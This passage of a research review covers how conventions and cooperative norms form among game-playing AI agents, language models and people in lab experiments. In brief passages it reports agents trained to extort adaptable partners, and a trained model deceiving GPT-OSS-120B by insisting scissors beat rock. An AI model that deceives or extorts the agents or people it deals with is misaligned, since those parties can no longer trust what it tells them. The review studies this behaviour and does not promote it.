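The paper tests this in three games. In the first, two players each choose one of eight actions per round for 20 rounds, and score only if their choices match. In the second, they move around an open space and have to meet at one of six landmarks, but each can tell where the other is heading only from its velocity. The third, Task-Relay, has five ways to manufacture an object. Only one player can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so the players do best if one prepares the next tool while the other works.

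The table shows scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value. In each cell, the first figure is for ConventionPlay, using whichever of its two ways of sorting conventions did better overall, and the second is for the best other method. All figures are percentages of the game's maximum score, which many of the partners weren't capable of reaching.

| Game | Partners with one convention | Trained adaptable partners | Hand-coded adaptable partners |
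|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 | 17.2 / 15.9 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 | 36.6 / 27.9 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 | 58.6 / 24.8 |

ConventionPlay did better with every kind of adaptable partner, and its advantage was by far the largest in Task-Relay. Agents trained by other methods often got stuck there because each player kept making harmless moves while waiting for the other to commit, so neither had anything to adapt to.

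Testing a partner hurts performance when the partner can't change. In the matching game, when a partner was committed to the worst convention, most other methods adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. The paper reports a loss of 5% or less with such partners, but the loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some of the conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74 there, compared with 81 for the best alternative.

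This evidence is behavioural, since the researchers didn't probe the agents' memory. The training also included an exercise in identifying the partner, so the agents didn't learn to do this from the game's reward alone. The agents worked with varied partners on the same task, and the researchers specified how many conventions the method should look for. We don't yet know whether agents could learn to test their partners this way across thousands of different kitchens.

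### One game, step by step

A simplified version of the matching game, with invented payoffs, shows how a default convention and adaptation can work together. Both players get 10 points if they both choose A, 7 if they both choose B, 4 if they both choose C, and nothing if they differ. The agent's default is A. Its partner's default is C, and the partner can switch to B but can't play A. Like the hand-coded partners in *ConventionPlay*, the partner keeps to its default until it sees the agent choose another option it can play, then copies that choice for the rest of the game.

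| Round | Agent | Partner | Points each | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0 | The partner has a different default |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | The partner did not follow when it saw A |
| 3 | B | C | 0 | Nothing yet about B, which the partner is seeing for the first time |
| 4 | B | B | 7 | The partner can follow B |
| 5 to 20 | B | B | 7 per round | There is no reason to change |

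Each player ends up with 119 points. If the agent had switched to C for good after the first round, each would have had 76. If it had kept playing A, each would have had nothing. With a partner who can only play C, the same testing would have used up four rounds and left each player with 64 points, 12 fewer than if the agent had switched after the first round.

If the partner's default had also been A, the pair would have scored 200. The agent would have learned almost nothing about its partner, because a partner who can only play A would have looked the same as one who can play all three. A probe of the agent's memory could not have distinguished the two kinds of partner. That would not have meant the agent was poor, since there may be nothing to find out when a shared convention works from the start.

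Training in many scenarios could teach such an agent a sensible default, like choosing whatever earns the most reward, and training with many partners could teach it when to abandon that default.

But adaptation can also require a convention. If one player starts with A and the other with C, and each copies the other's last move, they will swap choices every round and never match. They need a rule for who follows whom, and even that may not be enough. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a signalling game in which two language models both designed strategies where the first player kept to a fixed code and the second adapted to it. The strategies were still incompatible because they used different ways for the second player to learn the code.

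## Laboratory games between people

Economists have run experiments that resemble varied training, with people instead of agents. Participants play a long series of different games with partners who change each round, and the researchers look for a common rule in their choices. Unlike newly created agents, these participants already have habits from outside the laboratory.

### Seventy-five different stag hunts

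The closest human counterpart to training across many kitchens comes from Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*. They had people play 75 stag hunts (games where cooperation pays best but is risky) in a row, with new payoffs each time. A player's own payoffs were:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 370 + ε | ε |
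| Player plays safe | y + ε | y + ε |

In each round, y was a random number from 1 to 369 and ε a random number from 1 to 50. Adding ε to every payoff changed the numbers on the screen without changing the incentives. The options had neutral labels, and their positions in the table swapped at random, so a convention had to depend on the payoffs rather than on a habit such as "choose the first row".

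Hunting stag pays better on average if the chance that the partner will do the same is above y/370. That is 27% when y is 100, and 81% when y is 300. Three general rules were available:

| Rule | Choice when y = 100 | Choice when y = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance: aim for the outcome that is best for both | Stag | Stag |
| Risk dominance: choose what pays best if the partner is equally likely to do either | Stag | Safe |
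| Security: choose the option with the highest guaranteed payoff | Safe | Safe |

Rankin and colleagues found that when groups playing repeated stag hunts settled on a convention, it was always payoff dominance. Most economists at the time had expected risk dominance.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with 12 cohorts of eight people. Each person played every other member of their cohort once in each block of seven rounds, in scrambled order and without knowing who the partner was. Cooper and Van Huyck counted a rule as a cohort's convention if it matched at least 80% of choices in the last 15 rounds. Eight cohorts settled on payoff dominance, and a ninth just missed with 79%. None settled on either of the other rules.

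In four cohorts, all eight people hunted stag in each of the last 15 rounds, even though it was the riskier choice in eight of those rounds. But three of the four cohorts that didn't form a convention hunted stag less often at the end than at the start.

### The same stag hunt every time

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight experiments in which 970 people each played the same stag hunt every round with changing partners. Where hunting stag was the riskier choice, the share of people doing so by the eighth round ranged from none to all across sessions. People hunted stag more often when it required less confidence that their partner would do the same.

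People who played varied games were more likely to find the better convention, but the fixed games were also harder. In 72% of the fixed versions that Dal Bó and colleagues examined, hunting stag made sense only if the partner was at least 67% to 80% likely to do the same. In the varied series, the required likelihood ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, and stag was the less risky choice about half the time. Those easy rounds may have taught people to trust each other in the hard ones. That would still be transfer between games, but it would result from the easy games rather than from variety itself. A fairer test would compare one hard game with a varied series of equally hard ones.

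A new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. In each round, participants played sixteen stag hunts with different payoffs simultaneously. At intermediate levels of risk, they hunted stag less often than people who played one game at a time. Perhaps seeing the games together made them notice how much riskier some were than others.

Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, call the coordination in the original experiment "anomalously high". They ran a version with a wider range of payoffs, including games in which one choice was best whatever anyone else did. Steiner and Stewart's proof about learning across games requires such extremes and predicts risk dominance. In this version, hunting stag paid 500 with a partner who did the same and 100 otherwise, while the safe option paid Q. Players following risk dominance would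 switch to the safe option once Q passed 300, while those following payoff dominance would switch only at 500.

Over 100 rounds, play approached payoff dominance, whether people saw Q exactly or only a private estimate of it. Among those who saw it exactly, individual switching points ranged from 344 to 504, excluding a couple of erratic players, so people did not follow the path the theory describes. Van Huyck and colleagues caution that features of the design may explain the result better than any general human preference for payoff dominance.

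### What people brought with them

The cohorts in that experiment did not all adopt the same general convention. In one, everyone hunted stag whenever Q was below 500. In another, players switched to the safe option at 400, with almost no exceptions. If a member of each had met in a game where Q was 450, the first would have hunted stag and earned 100, while the second would have played safe and earned 450.

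A cohort therefore resembles a single training run, because its members change partners every round but have all learned together. None of these experiments paired people from different cohorts, the equivalent of cross-play. Cooper and Van Huyck acknowledge that their participants knew their partners had the same experience, and that the results might differ without fixed cohorts.

We can roughly estimate from their figures how often two people from different cohorts would both have hunted stag if they had met and kept to their habits. The estimate is 78% for the last 15 rounds, when people hunted stag 88% of the time on average, and 73% for the first 15, so much of the agreement between cohorts was there early on. It was not there in the first round, when only 51% of people hunted stag, though that game's payoffs may have discouraged them.

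After their experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues asked participants how they had made their choices. They concluded from the answers that people had started from wishful thinking, not from a principle such as payoff dominance. In the cohorts that ended up more cautious, many people had been cautious from the start, and the others had to follow. The groups were apparently choosing among rules that their members already found natural. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how one existing rule wins and spreads than of how a rule first appears.

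Shared ideas about what is natural could explain why separate groups of people agree more than separate training runs do. Stag hunts are also a fairly easy case because one convention has a higher payoff than the other. If the conventions had been equally good, like keeping left and keeping right, people could not have used payoff dominance to choose between them.

### A five-dollar bet

Cooper and Van Huyck's study grew out of a bet about whether a convention learned in stag hunts would carry over to a different game. In the new game, eight people each choose a number from 1 to 7 and do best by matching the lowest number that anyone else chooses. All eight earn most if everyone chooses 7, but a single low choice lowers the others' earnings. Van Huyck bet $5 that groups that had learned to hunt stag would all choose 7, and Cooper bet that they would fall back on low numbers. They tested two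 groups that had learned to hunt stag, and both quickly fell back on low numbers.

Aiming high requires much more trust in the new game. If each person is 80% likely to aim high, the chance that everyone else does so is 80% with one partner but only 0.8⁷ = 21% with seven.

For the full study, they varied which choice mattered. In each round, the target T was the lowest, second lowest or some other ranked choice among the other seven people, up to the highest. Someone who chose X earned

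120 + 20T − 10(X − T)².

Each person earned 260 points if everyone chose 7 and 140 if everyone chose 1. Choosing a high number was risky when the target was the lowest choice, because a person who chose 7 lost 220 points if someone else chose 1. Choosing a high number was much safer when the target was the second-highest choice.

This game has seven options instead of two and a different payoff table, so no action carries over directly from the stag hunts. But the 12 cohorts that had played stag hunts chose higher numbers than 14 cohorts that had not. The difference was clearest when the target was a low-ranked choice, where choosing a high number required the most trust.

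Cohorts that had hunted stag more often also chose higher numbers. People's choices in their first stag hunt made no difference, which suggests that they carried over something they had learned in the group. The evidence is not overwhelming, since there were only 12 cohorts and the relationship was no longer significant at the 5% level under a stricter test (p = 0.06).

Cooper and Van Huyck also found that transfer can do harm. Some cohorts played 42 rounds with the target always at the same rank, while others had a different rank each round. Average choices were:

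| | Early rounds | Final rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Target always at the same rank | 4.27 | 5.16 |
| Rank of the target changes | 4.22 | 4.12 |

When the target was always the fourth, fifth or sixth lowest choice, people learned to choose 7. Those who faced changing ranks never reached that level. Their choices reflected what had worked in the previous round, almost regardless of whether the two rounds had similar ranks. Experience with low-ranked targets therefore led them to choose lower numbers even when higher ones would have been fairly safe. They were also worse at anticipating each other, missing the target by 0.49 on average in the final rounds, compared with 0.05 for cohorts whose target kept the same rank.

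So variety produced a general habit that earned less than separate habits for separate games, much as in Mengel's model, in which players treat different games as the same. Cooper and Van Huyck suggest that the clear break after the stag hunts made people think about general principles, while a constantly changing series encouraged them to repeat whatever had just worked. If they are right, the order of the scenarios matters as well as their number.

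A good convention does not always carry over after a clear break between games. Cooper and Van Huyck mention an experiment in which people who had learned to hunt stag in a repeated game did not go on to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation could have been sustained there.

### Habits carried into one-shot games

Cooperation in a stag hunt is in a player's own interest if the partner cooperates too. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, asked whether a cooperative habit would persist in situations where it costs money and brings nothing back. They first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners, under one of two sets of rules:

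| | Cooperative setting | Uncooperative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| One defects alone | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

If a partner cooperates until betrayed and defects from then on, betrayal in the cooperative setting gains 1 point immediately but loses 3 in each later round. There are seven later rounds on average, so the total loss is about 21 points. In the uncooperative setting, betrayal gains 2 points and loses about 0.4 in total afterwards. As expected, most people learned to cooperate in the cooperative setting and defect in the uncooperative one.

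After about 50 rounds, the 96 participants made several one-off decisions about sharing money with anonymous others. In one, they could give away part of a sum to someone who had no say in the matter. In another, a partner had trusted them with money, which the experimenters tripled, and they decided how much to return. A separate online experiment with 237 people repeated the giving decision, this time with recipients who had not played the earlier games. The average shares handed over were:

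| Decision | After the cooperative setting | After the uncooperative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to a passive recipient | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Returning money to a trusting partner | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Giving to a passive outsider, online | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The difference in giving cannot come from expectations about what the recipient will do, because the recipient does nothing. The online result also makes it unlikely that people were repaying the kindness or selfishness of earlier partners. Greater wealth does not explain why people in the cooperative setting gave more either, because Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting money, and these participants finished the first stage with slightly less than the others.

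The effect came mainly from people who relied on intuition. Participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier setting significantly affected the 65 people who got at least one wrong (p = 0.010) but not the 31 who got all three right (p = 0.413). The second group is small, but the effect also weakened significantly as the number of correct answers rose (p = 0.028). Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people had picked up a rule of thumb, which careful thinkers overrode once the situation changed.

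In a second experiment, with 122 new participants, those from the cooperative setting paid more to punish selfish behaviour that had not affected them. This is closer to a social norm than anything in the kitchen experiments, because people enforced a standard on others as well as following it. But the evidence on enforcement is mixed. In *From good institutions to good norms*, people contributed to a shared fund, with or without a central system that punished those who held back. The system made people more generous afterwards, but it had no significant direct effect on their willingness to punish others.

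Peysakhovich and Rand had no neutral group, so their results could mean that the cooperative setting made people kinder, that the other setting made them more selfish, or both. The settings also differed in more than their incentives. In the first experiment, people played 10 fairly long games in the cooperative setting and 45 very short ones in the other, and meeting many strangers in quick succession might itself make people less generous.

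The habit may also be short-lived. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which people moved from a repeated game that supported cooperation to one that did not. Cooperation dropped sharply, and what remained soon faded. In their own study, people made each later decision once and did not learn the results until the end, so the habit had no chance to fade.

Participants in *Habits of Virtue* practised only one kind of game but carried the habit into new games with new partners, so people evidently don't need varied scenarios for this transfer. They already see a prisoner's dilemma and a gift to a stranger as related. An agent without that background might need variety to discover the connection, and might not discover it even then.

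### Playing two games at once

People sometimes carry a habit from one game into another where a different habit would serve them better. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010), each person played two different games at the same time with different opponents. How people played one game, and how well they did, depended on what the other game was.

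The direction of the influence was partly predictable from how settled behaviour was in each game. Bednar and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when most pairs reach the same result. The published version, *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games* (2012), reports that common strategies from low-entropy games tended to spread to high-entropy games, but not the reverse.

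In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points a round if both always cooperate, 1 if both always defect, and an average of 2 if they take turns defecting. If a lone defector gets 8 points instead of 4, taking turns averages 4 points a round and becomes the best plan.

Bednar and colleagues found that people who played a turn-taking game alongside a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more in the turn-taking game and took turns more in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation in the turn-taking game would earn each player 1 point a round less than taking turns. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns would earn each player 1 point a round less if the pair would otherwise have cooperated, but 1 point more if they would otherwise have defected.

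When people learn both games together, it is hard to tell which habit came first. In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (2018), each person therefore played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one of them while continuing the old game with the other. Cooperation and turn-taking again spilled over between the two kinds of game.

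## Social dilemmas and language-model agents

Two cooks who share every reward have no reason to cheat each other. When interests conflict, however, habitually cooperating with everyone can put a player at a disadvantage, as it apparently did for the restrained players in HarvestPatch. To survive among strangers, a cooperative norm therefore has to include a way of responding to those who break it.

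### Ten rounds with a defector

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Tit-for-tat is the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, a player's total depends on both players' rules:

| Player's rule | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
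|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Someone who always cooperates hands a defector 50 points, so any partner who learns from experience will soon start defecting. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to a defector, and it gives the partner a reason to cooperate, since 30 points is better than 14. (A partner who knew which round was the last could earn 32 by defecting only then.)

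Tit-for-tat can also survive in a population of mostly defectors. If a share p of the population plays it and everyone else always defects, tit-for-tat averages 30p + 9(1 − p) and defection averages 14p + 10(1 − p). Tit-for-tat scores higher when p is above 1/17, or about 6%.

But strangers can disagree about how to reciprocate. Suppose a tit-for-tat player meets someone who also copies the last move but opens by defecting. They take turns defecting, and each ends up with 25 points instead of 30. If the first player instead defects forever after one betrayal, each gets only 13. Players who reciprocate therefore also need shared conventions about how to begin and when to forgive.

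### From adapting to cooperating

Self-interested agents that learn to play a prisoner's dilemma together usually end up defecting. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with a mixture of partners can prevent this. Their agents played 100-round games in which mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point a round and mutual defection earned nothing. A lone defector gained 2 points while the other player lost 1.

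Each learning agent, a small recurrent network, played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple programs. Each program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could tell who they were playing only from the partner's moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both of the learning algorithms used.

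Weis and colleagues explain this by reproducing the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only with the random programs. It learned to identify a program's behaviour during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its adaptable partner, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training reinforced the moves that paid, across games.

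To see how extortion works, suppose an agent always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner who always defects earns nothing. One who always cooperates averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 points a round, so an adaptable partner will cooperate. The extorting agent then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. When both players reward cooperation only part of the time like this, each does better by cooperating more.

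In the mixed pool, these stages happen at the same time. The random programs keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to pressure from other learners. When Weis and colleagues removed the programs, the agents had no need to learn to adapt, and they defected. The agents also defected when they were told who their partners were, because they no longer had to infer this from their partners' moves.

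The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. For one algorithm, removing the programs also changed the pretraining data. With the other, pairs of extorting agents initially moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

Partway through training, the agents were already defecting heavily against programs that did not behave like tit-for-tat, so they had not learned to cooperate with partners in general. They may instead have learned to cooperate with partners who can punish defection. Training with varied partners produced this cooperation, but only in a single game with fixed payoffs. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would cooperate in a different dilemma or with learners from a separate training run.

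### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation before they play their first game, which might help them do better, but reinforcement learning can remove this advantage. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs in the table above. To discourage recall, they left out the game's name and called the moves A and B. Every model initially scored more points than constant defection would earn, and every model's score fell to that level with training.

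The same thing happened in two bargaining games, where the trained models learned to ask for everything. In both games, the pair earns most if items go to whoever values them more. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. In Trust-and-Split, the players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other, but each player knows only its own hand.

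Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into the learning rule. Ordinary training reinforces an action in round t according to its advantage A₁(t), meaning how much better the player's later rewards turned out than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight. If things have been going well for the player, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner. If things have been going badly, it discourages them.

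Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for the partner. If the player's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. The total is +0.62, so training reinforces cooperation. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −2.62 and training discourages cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and stopped cooperating with defectors after losing the first round. In the bargaining games, the average points per round were as follows, with the first-named player's score first:

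| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

A defector gains a lot from an unconditional cooperator but very little from an Advantage Alignment agent, so the Advantage Alignment agents had learned to resist exploitation. However, they also exploited cooperators by taking more than their share.

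The agents also kept cooperating when they faced a tougher kind of new opponent. Piche and colleagues froze the agents and trained a fresh model to earn as much as possible against them in Trust-and-Split. The fresh model learned to cooperate. When they instead trained a fresh model against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that they ran with little reasoning, it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

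The results provide less evidence about whether separate training runs agree. When two Advantage Alignment agents played together, both came from the same run, so the first row shows self-play scores. Two of the eight runs settled on greedy play, and agents from those runs would presumably have made poor partners for the other six. The results also don't show whether cooperation transfers to unseen games, because Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game. When they applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down.

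Another result seems to conflict with Weis and colleagues' account. The Advantage Alignment agents played about half their games against earlier versions of themselves. When Piche and colleagues kept these partners but removed the reciprocity term, the agents became greedy in every run, so varied partners were evidently not enough here. The most likely reason is that earlier versions of an agent are too similar to each other, whereas Weis and colleagues' random programs ranged from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting. Nobody has yet tried such a broad pool with language models in these games.

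### Six models in four dilemmas

Most language models that meet each other in practice will not have had special training in reciprocity. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models as they came, instructing each one to maximise its own points. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. They played with each other in every combination across four dilemmas:

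- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone
- the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other's price
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

Nearly all the models defected almost every time when they played only once. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The models were instructed to seek points for themselves, so defection was arguably the correct answer. Their behavior is more revealing when cooperation is in their own interest.

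Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules in four ways that can reward cooperation. Under repetition, the same players meet repeatedly. Under reputation, players get new partners every round and can see those partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows the records of the partners' earlier partners. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a program that might, for example, cooperate only if every player has delegated to it. Contracts commit players to payments that depend on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

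In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a contract transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the other player. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears.

The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the published payoffs.

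| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

In theory, cooperation can be a stable outcome under any of these rules. With repetition, for example, a player who betrays a partner in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point but could lose 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average. The models mostly applied this reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated much less in the public goods game, where it also holds. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma was easier partly because it appeared so often in the models'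 training data. If so, some of their success came from recalling a famous game, which is a poor basis for a norm that has to work in unfamiliar games.

Changing partners reduced cooperation even more. Cooperation under reputation was at most about half what it was under repetition. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Their written reasoning was often about their own payoffs and uncertainty about the other player, and almost never about social norms.

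In a stag hunt under the same reputation rules, the models averaged 4.96 of a possible 5 points, so they could coordinate with a stream of new partners when nobody gained by cheating. Unfamiliar partners alone therefore don't seem to be the problem. The models lacked a shared way of policing one another.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection in a population where better-performing models spread, and average payoffs rose to between 99 and 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts. But selection can raise payoffs this much by removing models that fit in badly, so the result doesn't show that the remaining models would cooperate with a newcomer.

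Other evidence suggests that models' behaviour in dilemmas varies widely. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in a prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning and varied how much of the game's history they saw. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% with 80 rounds of it. Two Llama models cooperated in almost every round, however much history they saw. That would be reassuring only if they met no defectors, since otherwise they cooperated with defectors too.

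### Joining a community with unknown rules

Many human norms are local, unlike tit-for-tat, which an agent can use anywhere. A visitor to another country can't know in advance where people queue or which door they use, but can find out by watching. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn local norms this way.

The model plays a newcomer in a grid-shaped café, shop or other public place with five to nine scripted characters, who belong to three groups marked by shirt colour. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. One hidden norm applies to everyone, and a red X appears for one step on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer gains 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

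Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms:

| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Everyone must walk clockwise round the outer ring |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must form a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit |

The norms are deliberately arbitrary. If the test had used a familiar rule such as "don't push in", a model could have passed by remembering it from its training text, without learning anything from the people around it. The library also contains opposite norms, such as walking clockwise in one community and anticlockwise in another. An agent with a fixed habit of going clockwise, like some of the kitchen agents, would follow the rule in the first community but constantly break it in the second. To succeed in both, it has to find out which rule applies.

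The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, acting and updating a written hypothesis about the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the hypothesis and test the model three times in the café and three times in a place it hasn't seen. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes both goals without a violation. The success rates were:

| Newcomer | Café | New place |
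|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best conventional reinforcement-learning agent | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Once strong models had a hypothesis about the norm, they applied it almost as well in a new place as in the café. This is transfer between scenarios, though all the places are grids with similar tasks. People reached 88%, but that figure is based on the best performance seen for each of 25 norms, not the average.

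The reinforcement-learning agents, which trained for a million steps on each norm, failed in a different way. They completed the café task almost perfectly when violations and collisions weren't penalized, but when they were, the agents avoided them by waiting for more than half their steps.

### Learning from other people's behaviour

The language models' hypotheses about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after someone else had, and hardly at all after others had followed it. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It then saw characters break this supposed rule 173 times without a red X, and dropped the idea only after its own next violation.

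Good behaviour can be as informative as an offence. Six of the access norms concern the left, bottom and right doors, and each either requires everyone to use one of them or forbids everyone from using it. If a newcomer sees someone leave by the left door without getting a red X, that rules out three of the six norms. If the newcomer leaves by the bottom door and gets a red X, that also rules out three, but the newcomer loses 20 points. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

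Li and colleagues also checked whether successful models were just copying what most characters did. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the other characters an extra, unenforced habit, such as pausing after every step. The model stayed perfect on six of the eight but made mistakes on the other two, which suggests it could usually, but not reliably, distinguish a norm from a widespread habit. Opus 5, the strongest model, had a related weakness in that it had invented 43% of the rules in its final hypotheses.

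To see whether training could improve this ability, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four exercises:

| Exercise | Success with held-out norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

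The best result corresponds to 7 successes in 51 games, which is modest, especially because the held-out norms were similar to those in training. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each family of norms, so models trained on clockwise walking, for example, were tested on anticlockwise walking. On the training exercises, the model's accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 80%, but after training its hypotheses still barely changed in response to what others did.

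This is the closest language-model equivalent to training across many kitchens, and variety produced little general skill. But the test may have underestimated what variety can do. Li and colleagues used one small model and relatively few norms. They also trained it on isolated moments from games, so it never earned a reward for early actions that would help it discover the norm later. Weis and colleagues' agents, which did learn to read their partners, earned rewards over whole games. Training larger models on complete visits to hundreds of communities would better test whether agents can learn how to learn norms.

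### Conventions from human text

A language model may learn some conventions from its pretraining text instead of by playing. That text describes a wide range of situations and was written by people who already share many conventions, so a model could learn from it that people queue in order of arrival and that someone carrying something hot has priority. Models and people would then have common ground that two kitchen agents from separate runs lacked.

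Some evidence supports this. Chirra and colleagues' Overcooked programs worked together even when different families of models had written them. In Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the models were partly cooperative before any training in the game, but they lost this within one course of reinforcement learning, so a cooperative start provides little protection against further training. *CoopEval*'s models must have encountered reciprocity many times in their training text, yet they rarely applied it to strangers, which suggests that exposure to a norm does not ensure that a model will follow it.

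It is also unclear whether models share one set of dispositions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models. Since these models were trained on much of the same text, the differences probably come in large part from the further training that each company adds.

Better evidence could come from problems with several solutions that have equally good payoffs. People often solve these by choosing the option that stands out, called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models. If people choose option i with probability pᵢ and models choose it with probability qᵢ, a person and a model will match with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ.

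Suppose there are four options, and 70% of people choose the first while the rest divide equally among the others. Two people will match 52% of the time. If models choose in the same proportions, a model and a person will match 52% of the time too. But if every model chooses the fourth option, two models will always match, and a model and a person will match only 10% of the time. Agreement among models, even from different companies, is therefore not evidence that they share conventions with people. The options should also appear in different orders and under different labels, in case the models prefer the first one listed.

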